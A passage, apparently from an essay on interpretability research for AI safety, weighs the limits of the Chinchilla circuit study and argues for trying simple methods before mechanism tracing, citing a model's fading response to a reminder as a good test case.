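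Even so, the Chinchilla study shows how far the ambitious programme has to go. Lieberum and colleagues set a demanding standard: they wanted an explanation that could predict the model's behaviour on a wider range of prompts. They did labour-intensive work to explain how the model chooses one of four letters, but their explanation only partly held when the letters changed. The neuron studies of 2026 have since made the units of large models easier to read, but they did not explain a whole behaviour of the kind that concerns Anthropic.

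For most current safety questions, it therefore makes sense to try simple methods first. Tracing a mechanism is worth the extra work when those methods leave an important question open, as they did with Mythos 5. The model's fading response to the reminder would be a good place to start, because researchers could judge the result by both standards: whether it explains why the reminder loses its effect, and whether it helps the model keep following the reminder.
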